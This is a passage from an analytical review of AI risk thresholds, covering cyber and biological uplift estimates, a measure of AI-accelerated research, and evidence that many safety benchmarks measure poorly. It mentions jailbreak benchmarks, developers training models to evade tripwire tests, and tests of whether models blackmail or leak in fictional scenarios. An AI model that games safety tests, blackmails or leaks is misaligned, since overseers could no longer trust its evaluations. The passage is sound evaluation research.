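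These are fair arguments for a minimum, but a test that only measures whether a model can ever finish cannot distinguish GPT-5.5 from Mythos Preview or Astra. For leading developers, it no longer works as a warning and can serve only as a permanent requirement. It may be more useful for companies a generation behind. Anterola and colleagues also suggest higher levels, for finding unknown software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets, but they haven't worked out triggers for these levels as precise as the trigger for the lowest. They mention a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software.

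### The release calculation

To see which release conditions would be acceptable, Anterola and colleagues estimate the harm from a model like Mythos Preview in dollars. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate draws on a review of 27 earlier ones and combines a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and global spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI came to only $16.6 billion in 2024, but this is better read as a lower bound because many victims never report.

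Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack. One is ransomware against large companies, with 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed and cost $4 million each, for a total of $100 billion. They assume that public access to the model would lead to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of these would succeed, because Mythos Preview finished the simulated attack 6 times out of 10. The added harm is 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year. Across all ten kinds of attack, the added harm is $67.9 billion.

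As a benchmark for acceptable harm, they borrow the $1 billion in California's and New York's definitions of catastrophe. Dividing $1 billion by $67.9 billion gives 0.0147, so everything the developer does, from checking identities to detecting misuse, would together have to reduce expected harm by about 98.5 percent from its level under public access. The remaining 1.5 percent is a share of the expected harm, not the share of customers who may use the model.

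A developer would find that target demanding. Suppose one criminal in ten gets past the identity checks, refusals halve the model's usefulness to those who do, usage limits halve the number of attacks they can launch, and monitoring misses half of those attacks. Multiplied together, these leave 1.25 percent of the original danger. If stolen accounts and leaks add another half a percentage point, the total is 1.75 percent, and the developer misses the target.

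Their own estimates for each release condition are below, with the range that comes from using $100 billion or $1 trillion as the baseline.

| Release condition | Added harm per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
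| Vetted users | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | under $0.01 billion | under $0.01 billion |

The safeguard target depends on the baseline. It would be about 7 percent of public exposure with a baseline of $100 billion, and about 0.7 percent with a baseline of $1 trillion.

### Which numbers are guesses

Outside evidence supports only the $500 billion total and the results of the simulated attack. Anterola and colleagues chose the number of attempts, success rates and damages for the ten kinds of attack so that the total would come to $500 billion. They also chose how many extra attempts a model would cause, and they give no source for their figures on the effect of each release condition. The conclusion that vetted access is safe enough depends almost entirely on those figures. They acknowledge all of this and describe the 1.5 percent as a target for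 auditors, who would have to measure how often false identities, stolen accounts and attempts to trick the model succeed.

A larger problem is that the simulated attack hardly affects the result. About 73 percent of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, common malware, fraudulent business emails and ransomware against small firms, none of which resembles a 32-step takeover of a corporate network. By this calculation, a model that never finished the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion a year in harm, fifty times the benchmark. The same figures imply that older models below the proposed threshold should not have been publicly available either. Anterola and colleagues maintain that the threshold doesn't depend on the dollar estimate. Errors in the estimate then wouldn't undermine the threshold, but the harm calculation also gives no reason to set it at the first full completion.

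The estimate for large companies is also uncertain. Anterola and colleagues multiplied success rates for each phase of an attack, taken mostly from the specialists' estimates for a different ransomware scenario, and got an 8.4 percent chance of success. The simulated attack gave 60 percent for what should be the same quantity. They report the disagreement and use the higher number. With the lower one, the added harm from attacks on large companies would fall from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion.

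Other choices lower the estimate. The formula compares all attacks with and without the model, but the calculation counts only the extra attempts and leaves out existing criminals who use the model to succeed more often. For example, the assumed success rate for phishing rises from 10 to 12 percent. Applying that increase to the 80 million attempts that already happen each year would add another $16 billion.

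Anterola and colleagues also leave out the benefit to defenders, who can use the same models to filter phishing emails and repair software. The total would fall to $43.1 billion if defences cancelled half of the harm from the simpler attacks, and to $18.25 billion if they cancelled all of it. Under most combinations of these assumptions, the harm from public access still exceeds $1 billion. At the central baseline, however, it would exceed that amount by less than a factor of three if the lower success rate were combined with perfect defence against the simpler attacks.

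### A yearly total against a single incident

The comparison with $1 billion is also weak because the statutory figure applies to damage from one incident, while the $67.9 billion is a total for a year. Phishing makes up $19.2 billion of that total, which on these assumptions means 1.92 million successful attacks at $10,000 each.

A comparison on the law's own terms gives a very different result. Only two of the ten kinds of attack cause more than $1 billion in damage per success on average: disrupting critical infrastructure ($3 billion) and compromising systems across a whole country ($10 billion). Anterola and colleagues assume that the model adds about 1.2 attempts a year of the first kind, with a 0.2 percent success rate, and about one attempt every four years of the second, with a 0.1 percent success rate. Under these assumptions, the model would add one successful attack of either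 kind roughly every 380 years.

That number is no more reliable than the $67.9 billion, since it depends on the assumption that models barely help the most capable attackers. But the two results can't both be compared with the same legal limit. Anterola and colleagues say they use $1 billion only as a reference for the order of magnitude. A regulator wanting to limit yearly losses would have to choose and defend a yearly figure, which might well be higher than $1 billion when existing losses are $500 billion.

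### Why biology produced no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, counting casualties instead of dollars. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, delivering it, and evading detection. As in the ransomware example, they multiply together the chances of success at each stage.

This limits what good advice can achieve. In a hypothetical example, a novice has a 50 percent chance of planning an attack correctly and a 0.1 percent chance of getting through the stages that require materials and practical skill. A model that gives perfect planning advice would double the overall chance of success, from 0.05 to 0.1 percent, but planning advice could not raise it any further.

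The calculation underestimates the risk if attackers can choose between several routes. If three independent ways of completing a stage each have a 10 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 27 percent. Anterola and colleagues think this applies to acquisition and delivery. They also expect the practical stages to become easier as AI systems design biological molecules and direct laboratory robots. They cite Brent and McKelvey, who dispute that hands-on experience is still such a barrier.

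Turning this structure into a number would require data on past attacks. Researchers can use records of breaches and complaints to correct a mistaken estimate about cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened in modern times, so there are no comparable records. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't assign even illustrative values to the number of attempts or the harm.

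They couldn't find a suitable indicator either. Models haven't reached the maximum score on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. The best models score about 52 percent and human experts about 22 percent. But the test mainly covers one of the six stages. Models have reached the maximum on long written questions about planning. Anthropic's laboratory trials come closest to covering a whole attack, but other evaluators can't repeat them. A controlled exercise by the research institute RAND, published in 2024, found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with a language model and plans made with only the internet. It used much older models, and it scored each plan as a whole, so it can't show which stage a model makes easier.

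Anterola and colleagues specify a future threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates and the uncertainty in them. A model would cross the threshold if it raised the overall chance of success by more than a preset factor, perhaps two, at the 90th percentile of the simulated cases. The increase would have to come mainly from help with acquiring, preparing and delivering the agent, because models already help with planning about as much as the tests can measure.

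The resulting number would still be expert opinion. A careful procedure can expose disagreement and stop one confident person from dominating, but it can't check estimates against attacks that haven't occurred. A factor-of-two threshold has the same weakness as "significant", because doubling a tiny chance adds less risk than doubling a moderate one. Since the scenarios involve mass casualties, the threshold could also miss an attack that killed 60 people, which would count as a catastrophe under California's law.

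### When AI speeds up AI research

For AI research, Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress itself, because there are no attackers or victims to count. The worry is that models could improve their successors so quickly that defences against every other danger fall behind, and that people would understand the new models less well.

Anthropic's experience shows why an objective test would be useful. In February 2026, when it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI-research threshold, it acknowledged that such decisions were becoming harder and depended on "more subjective" assessments than it would like. In April it clarified that "double the rate of progress" refers to progress in the models' abilities, not to researchers' productivity. Researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily double the rate of progress, because they may have to wait for computing power.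 Progress also compounds, so if a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power, two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold increase.

In July, Anthropic changed the threshold again to exclude cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if new ideas became harder to find, progress might fall to half its usual pace without AI but stay at the usual pace with it. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been, but a graph of model abilities would show no acceleration. Anthropic intends the threshold to mark the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, and admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

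Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They derive it by comparing OpenAI's Critical level, which requires five times the 2024 speed "for several months", with Anthropic's threshold, which requires twice the normal speed over a year. At twice the speed, a year brings two years of progress, or twelve extra months. At five times the speed, three months bring fifteen months of progress, which is also twelve extra months. The two thresholds therefore match if "several" means three. Google's wording, "substantially accelerating", is vague enough to fit.

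The test has three steps:

1. Measure the abilities of a company's models on one scale. Anterola and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score and can take in harder ones as models improve.
2. Work out the company's normal rate of progress from a fixed period in the past. If the period moved forward each year, a steady acceleration would keep raising the baseline and might never cross the threshold.
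3. Compare the newest model with the company's best model from at least three months earlier, and divide the rate of improvement by the normal rate.

They apply it to Mythos Preview, which scored 161. Anthropic's best model from at least three months earlier was Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days before Mythos Preview and scored 145. That is a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they use the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when the score rose from 122 to 138, or 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the two rates is 2.66, so Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold. When the gain is measured from Opus 4.6, which came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, the ratio is 3.29.

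This is the most usable of the three proposals because anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation. The numbers are rough, though, because Anterola and colleagues read the scores off a graph in Anthropic's report, Anthropic chose the benchmarks itself, and the baseline uses only two models.

The agreement with Anthropic's threshold is also weaker than it looks. If Anthropic kept up a ratio of 2.66 for a whole year, it would make more than two and a half years of normal progress, well past its own standard for speed. But the common threshold would not apply, because the ratio would stay below five. A minimum that every company can already accept will tend to be as lenient as the most lenient company's threshold.

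A high ratio also doesn't prove that AI caused the acceleration. A company might have bought far more computing power or hired more researchers. Anthropic and Google both require some connection to AI's contribution. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether spending on computing also jumped, but argue that a fivefold acceleration would justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because every other danger would arrive sooner. That seems right for a minimum threshold.

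The timing is harder to defend. A model's score reflects research that people and earlier models did before it existed, so the test can detect an acceleration only after that acceleration has produced a new model. The result also depends on the release date. If Anthropic had waited another 134 days to release Mythos Preview, the ratio would have fallen from 2.66 to 1.33 without any change in the model. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date when a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish that date, and an outside auditor might have to determine it.

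## Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

The indicators that Anterola and colleagues considered all measure what a model can do. Developers also publish scores for how safely a model behaves, such as how often it refuses criminal requests, avoids false statements or resists stereotypes. A regulator could set a threshold on one of these scores, but that makes sense only if the benchmark measures the behavior it claims to measure. Several studies from 2026 checked this and found that many benchmarks measure it poorly.

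### Construct validity

Researchers cannot measure safety directly, as they can length. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, and they call such properties constructs, hence the term construct validity. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe a procedure that Wallach and colleagues proposed for AI. Researchers start with a loose idea that people understand differently, such as harmlessness. They choose a precise definition for a particular purpose, such as "declines to give practical help with serious crimes". They then build a test, run it and check whether the scores fit the definition. If they go straight from the loose idea to a list of prompts, they have no definition to check the scores against.

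Two common checks are convergent validity, which means that tests of the same property agree, and discriminant validity, which means that tests of different properties give different results. Two good arithmetic tests should rank pupils in nearly the same order, while an arithmetic test and a reading test should agree less. If a new arithmetic test agreed more with the reading test than with other arithmetic tests, a teacher might suspect that its questions were too wordy.

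Researchers usually compare two AI benchmarks by their rank correlation, which is 1 if both rank models in the same order, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

### How researchers build benchmarks

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers from leading conferences that introduced benchmarks for language models. Most of these benchmarks test abilities such as reasoning or programming, and only about 8 percent test alignment, roughly how well a model follows human intentions and values. Of the papers that defined the property they measured, 47.8 percent used a contested definition, for example of harmlessness. Of all 445 papers, just over half gave evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

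Only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of 200 harmful requests and another refuses 86 percent. The margin of error on the difference is about six points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. A rule that allowed release at 88 percent would still approve the first model and block the second.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found further problems specific to them. They found that 68 percent use isolated single-turn exchanges, meaning one message and one answer. Only 38 percent ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. And 79 percent mainly report the share of answers that pass or fail, so an insult and instructions for making nerve gas can count equally. Yu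 and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and regard the percentages as approximate.

A typical safety score has been called a "proxy-of-a-proxy". Suppose a developer wants to know whether criminals can get useful help with fraud from its chatbot. It can't observe the criminals, so it writes 200 requests for help with fraud to stand in for theirs. Reading every answer closely would take too long, so a second AI model labels each one as a refusal or not. The developer then uses the share of refusals as a proxy for how little help the criminals would get.

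Both substitutions can go wrong. A real fraudster might ask for a polite letter from a bank, which doesn't look like fraud, or might spread the request over ten messages. The second model might label an answer as a refusal because it begins with an apology, even though the answer then provides the letter. For similar reasons, a drop in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 doesn't necessarily mean that users encounter half as much harm.

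Estimating harm from a benchmark score requires information that the score doesn't include. Yu and colleagues try to make such an estimate for copyright. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo complied with 0.6 percent of copyright-related requests that used known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). The researchers imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. They assume that 1 percent of queries use such jailbreaks, that 0.2 percent of the model's failures lead to a legal claim, and that a typical award is $31,591. Multiplying the annual queries by the three rates and the typical award gives about $14,000 a year.

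With a million daily users, the cost would be a thousand times as high, though the benchmark score would be the same. The estimate is only an illustration, because the 1 percent covers jailbreaks on every subject, but it shows how little readers can learn from the 0.6 percent alone.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies ideas from convergent and discriminant validity on a large scale. The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of abilities and 39 of safety, using at most 1,000 questions from each. They grouped the benchmarks by what their creators said they measured, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They excluded four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too close together and four with formatting problems, then compared how each pair of the remaining 48 ranked the models.

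Ability benchmarks generally agreed with others in their own group. But reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with knowledge benchmarks as with each other, so the two kinds may not measure separate abilities.

The safety benchmarks were less consistent. Agreement was often weak among refusal benchmarks, among bias benchmarks, and among benchmarks that test whether a model recognizes unsafe content. Many pairs had correlations near or below zero. Agreement was clearest for over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A single trait predicted models' answers across two over-refusal benchmarks almost as well as a separate trait for each. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, as one would expect.

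Safety benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with ability benchmarks than with others in their own group. For privacy and unsafe behavior, the correlation with ability was negative, so more capable models tended to score worse.

A model's accuracy on BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, can reflect its reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must then choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be relying on a stereotype, or it may have failed to notice that the passage doesn't say. BBQ's accuracy score can't distinguish the two, and it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. It is also often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

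A test's format also affected how it ranked models. The rankings from one multiple-choice refusal benchmark were closer to those from other multiple-choice tests than to those from refusal tests with free-form answers. Overall, a shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. A company that can choose its own refusal benchmark might therefore improve its ranking just by choosing one with a different format.

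Benchmarks can agree weakly even when each is well built. Desai and colleagues point out that a word like "bias" may cover several largely unrelated behaviors. That would still be a problem for a threshold on bias, because the result would depend on which behavior the regulator happened to test.

Scores on different safety tests can correlate when the tests cover similar enough topics. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared a jailbreak test with AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task a model completes when it can use software tools. The correlation was 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge, but with only 19 models, the plausible range was 0.17 to 0.97.

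### The search for a single refusal trait

Refusal seems the most promising safety property to measure, because developers deliberately train models to refuse. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a single refusal trait explains the scores on a popular benchmark. Its strict definition of validity requires that the trait exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores.

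Stewart and colleagues used data from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard that combines five datasets. Four plausibly test whether models refuse harmful requests, but on three of those, almost every model passed almost every question. That left HarmBench, with 398 usable requests and results for 81 models. Two AI judges had graded each answer, and Stewart and colleagues counted it as a pass only if both gave full marks. By this standard, the models passed 67 percent of the time.

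Stewart and colleagues first tested how many traits are needed to predict the models' answers. If models differ only in how inclined they are to refuse, one number for each model, combined with the properties of each request, should predict the answers well. They fitted statistical models with one trait and with several to 80 percent of the answers, then predicted the rest. The best version with one trait assigned the actual answers an average probability of about 72 percent (a geometric mean). A version with three traits reached about 77 percent, using separate traits for direct requests, requests placed in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

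A single trait does not explain the HarmBench scores, and the copyright requests seem to be the main reason. Whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends largely on whether it memorized them in training, which has little to do with declining a dangerous request. When Stewart and colleagues removed the copyright requests, two traits still predicted better than one in every trial, but only by about 76 percent to 75 percent.

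The second test was for differences between developers. If two models are equally inclined to refuse, it shouldn't matter who made them. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, matching them by overall refusal score. The developer still made a difference on 13 of the 398 requests. When they matched the models separately for each of the three kinds of request, the developer made a difference on only one. The overall score had probably combined different strengths, although the groups were small and separate matching can hide real differences between developers.

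However, some evidence suggests that a safety benchmark can measure mainly one trait. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzes MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful requests, and finds that one trait dominates the answers. It also cites research on the inner workings of models in which a single internal direction controls refusal. The MultiJail finding may be compatible with the HarmBench results, in which the traits for direct requests and longer scenarios were closely related, with a correlation of 0.785. A score for direct harmful requests alone may therefore come close to measuring a single trait.

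A model that refuses readily is not necessarily safe. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. One trait explained 47 percent of the variation between models, while three traits, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent. Scores on two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, were closely correlated (0.89), but models that did well on them tended to do badly on a test of over-refusal.

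This makes a simple average misleading. Suppose a company averages five refusal tests and one over-refusal test. A model that refuses everything scores 100 on the first five and zero on the last, for an average of 83. A model that refuses 80 percent of the harmful requests and answers 90 percent of the harmless ones is more useful, but its average is lower, at just under 82.

Wang and colleagues found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which asks a model to read records of AI agents' actions and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score combines precision, the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

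score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives it a score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

### Safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues raised a broader objection in *Safetywashing* (2024). Many safety scores rise as models become more capable in general, so a company can present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety, a practice they called safetywashing.

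To measure it, they combined 12 ability benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models. The score was the weighted sum of benchmark results that captured the most variation between the models, about 71 percent. They then calculated the score's rank correlation with each safety benchmark, reversing safety scores where necessary so that higher always meant safer.

| Property | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
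|---|---|---|
| Recognizing what is ethical | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench requests | −0.31 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | WMDP | −0.88 |

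Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they tested tracked capability closely. Sometimes the result depended on the scoring rule. On the same questions, two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy had correlations of 0.955 and 0.201 with accuracy.

Later work supports much of this. Desai and colleagues also found that scores on ethics benchmarks and BBQ's accuracy score correlate with model capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single capability number per model predicts most benchmark scores well, although some models are unusually strong in one area, such as coding.

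However, a benchmark's correlation with capability can vary with the score used and the models tested. On R-Judge, Wang and colleagues found that the headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with a general-knowledge test across 20 models, while the share of safe records that a model recognized had a correlation of only 0.16. Across their first nine models, the correlation for safe records was 0.85. In another test, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, though that change could be due to chance. Results from 26 models in 2024 therefore can't establish how strongly a benchmark will correlate with capability in current models.

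A high correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is invalid. More capable models may in fact repeat fewer common misconceptions. Ren and colleagues mainly object to presenting such gains as safety progress when a bigger model would have produced them anyway. They also acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

### When a threshold rewards capability

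The problem becomes more serious if a regulator uses such a score to approve releases. Suppose developers may release any model that scores at least 80 on a benchmark of ethical knowledge. One company's model scores 74. The company then trains a much larger model with the same safety methods, and it scores 83 because it understands the questions better. The company may release this model, even though it is more dangerous than the first because it is better at finding software flaws and knows more about pathogens.

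Correlation with general capability is less of a problem for a benchmark meant to detect danger. WMDP tests for knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, and a developer wants to know when a model gains such knowledge, even if its other abilities improve at the same time. But WMDP scores track general capability so closely that almost any strong model would exceed a threshold based on them. Such a threshold, like one based on compute, would mostly serve to select models for closer study.

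### Whether an imperfect test can be a tripwire

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that a benchmark used as a tripwire doesn't need to measure safety accurately. Burnt toast can set off a smoke detector, but the detector is still useful because most fires produce smoke and checking the kitchen takes little effort. Wang and colleagues' view of validity supports part of this reply. They hold that a score is valid or invalid for a particular use, so the same benchmark can be good enough for one decision and unsuitable for another.

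For a tripwire, missing a dangerous model is usually much worse than a false alarm. Suppose four out of 20 models are dangerous. A crude test flags all four and six harmless models, so the developer carries out six unnecessary investigations. A second test makes only one mistake instead of six, but it lets a dangerous model through because it flags only three of the four.

AgentHarm shows that a benchmark can suit one use and not another. It counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score among 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, but it is a small model and may have failed some tasks for lack of skill. The score is therefore a poor measure of whether a model refuses harmful tasks. It could work quite well as a warning, because it gets worse when a model is both willing and able to do them.

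Refusal benchmarks are less reliable warnings of danger. A model that explains how to build a bomb during a test clearly has a problem, but a model that refuses every request in the test may still help someone who phrases the request differently. Yu and colleagues suggest treating benchmark failure rates as lower bounds on the risk in actual use and adding a safety margin. The margin is sensible, but the failure rate is not a true lower bound when the test is harder than ordinary use. In their copyright example, the 0.6 percent failure rate applies only to jailbreaks, which they put at 1 percent of queries, so the rate across all queries could be far lower.

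Developers can also train a model to avoid the tripwire, for instance by making it refuse more requests of every kind. A second tripwire for over-refusal would detect this, but not a model trained on requests that closely resemble the test.

The tripwire argument therefore supports using a benchmark to start an investigation but not to permit a release, since that would mean taking the lack of an alarm as evidence of safety. A benchmark that awards pass marks or safety grades needs much stronger evidence that its scores measure what they appear to measure.

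Even for a tripwire, a narrow test is easier to defend than a broad one. Stewart and colleagues note that claims about particular behaviors in HarmBench can hold even if the overall score doesn't measure a single trait. For example, a developer could investigate any model that complies with more than five of the 199 direct requests, without deciding whether the full score measures refusal, let alone safety.

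A short test can also help a developer notice changes in a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each request based on the model's previous answers, and about ten requests were enough to estimate the full score on several benchmarks. This cut the cost by 97 to 99 percent, so a developer could repeat the test after every update and investigate any sudden drop in the score. But the short version has the same faults as the full benchmark, and the researchers caution that reproducing a benchmark's score doesn't show that the benchmark predicts safety in actual use.

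## Whether test scores predict real-world harm

Predictive validity is how well a benchmark score predicts what happens outside the test. It can be low even when the benchmark accurately measures what it is meant to measure. For example, a model might answer virology questions better than most virologists without making a biological attack more likely, because attackers may fail for reasons that more knowledge wouldn't fix.

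Other fields can wait to see whether a test predicts what it is meant to predict. A university, for example, can compare students' entrance exam results with their grades three years later, and drop an exam that turns out to be useless. AI developers can't do this for catastrophic harm, because it is rare and no one may cause it deliberately to calibrate a test. Acting on a score also makes it harder to tell whether the score was right. If a model scores high, its developer adds safeguards, and no attack follows, no one can tell from the record whether the safeguards worked or the score was a false alarm.

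### Three types of assessment

Developers therefore use substitutes, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) sorts into three types. The type that requires the least work is a relative capability assessment, which takes a few days. The developer runs the same benchmarks on a new model and on an older one that it already considers safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer concludes that it is safe too. The developer doesn't need to know which score would indicate danger, but it can't use this method to show that a model is safe if the model outscores all its predecessors. Any mistake in judging the older model safe also carries over to the new one.

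In a bottleneck assessment, which takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, experts first decide what holds attackers back, such as a lack of practical laboratory skill. Testers then check whether the model could make up for it. If novices with the model still perform well below experts, the developer can treat the bottleneck as intact. But the experts may choose the wrong bottleneck. If they focus on inventing new weapons, for example, they could miss a model that is bad at that but could still help someone make an existing one.

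In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of an attack using safe substitutes. This is the most realistic type of test, and it doesn't depend on guessing where the bottlenecks are. But a well-equipped test laboratory removes some of the obstacles that real attackers face, such as obtaining materials and a place to work. The Frontier Model Forum calls these studies extremely resource-intensive and suggests that developers might best use them occasionally to gauge the risk from AI in general, instead of repeating them for every model.

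### Expert question sets

The best-known question set in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test. For each question, the model or person must pick all the correct statements from a list. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58 percent, compared with 22 percent for human experts.

The research organisation Epoch AI considers this test much more informative about real risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench (a broad test of biology research skills), partly because its questions target tacit knowledge, which people normally pick up by doing the work. Even so, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack.

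### Trials with people

An uplift trial comes closer to measuring real-world harm, because it measures what people achieve with the model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) compares the human trials since 2023. The table shows several of these trials and a newer one by Anthropic. The ranges are 95 percent intervals, which show roughly the plausible sizes of the true effect.

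| Participants | What they did | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 experts (2024) | Tasks about several kinds of weapons | No significant effect |
| 57 novices (2026) | Biology tasks on a computer | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) |
| 28 PhD-level biologists (2026) | A written laboratory plan | 4.3 critical errors on average with Claude Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 |
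| 8 people (2025) | Laboratory work | No evidence of an effect |
| 10 people (2025) | Laboratory work | Better results with AI, but too few people to be sure |
| 153 novices (2026) | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 0.79 times as likely to finish (0.24 to 2.62) |

AI clearly helped with some of the desk work, but none of the laboratory trials established an effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two largest trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

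Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran the trial with 57 novices. Ten people without a scientific background worked through question sets, with AI for some tasks and only the internet for others. The other 47, who could program, usually did one longer coding task each, with or without AI. The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent.

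On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5 percent with the internet alone and 28 percent with AI, above the experts' 22 percent. The comparison with experts isn't quite fair, because they had at most 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. On one long virology task, AI made no clear difference: people scored 58 percent without it and 53 percent with it. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they gave every participant the key scientific paper. If so, AI may have helped on other tasks partly by finding the right source.

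Anthropic ran a trial with 28 biologists for its April 2026 system card (the report published with a model) on Claude Mythos Preview. The biologists had 16 hours to write a plan for recovering a virus, and graders checked 18 points at which a mistake would make the plan fail. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 of these mistakes notable. The group with Mythos Preview did significantly better than the group with only the internet, but even the best plan had two of these mistakes. Anthropic adds that a perfect plan would still leave a significant gap between writing the procedure and carrying it out.

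### The large laboratory trial

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested that gap directly. Between June and August 2025, their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that together imitate building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology content. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

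Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). The researchers had chosen the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and similar benchmarks.

Other results were more favorable to AI. In one core task, growing cells, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues then divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without. They also combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.42 times as high with AI as without, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this last analysis after the main result, so it deserves less weight than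 one planned in advance.

The trial was also too small. Before it began, the researchers assumed that 19 percent of people would finish without AI and 40 percent with it, a gap that about 150 people would have been enough to detect. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would take about 320 people in each group.

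Anterola and colleagues suggested that a biological threshold might be a doubling of an attacker's chance of success. The range of 0.24 to 2.62 includes both a doubling and no effect, so even the largest trial of its kind couldn't show whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed that threshold for these tasks.

### Why the scores and the trials diverge

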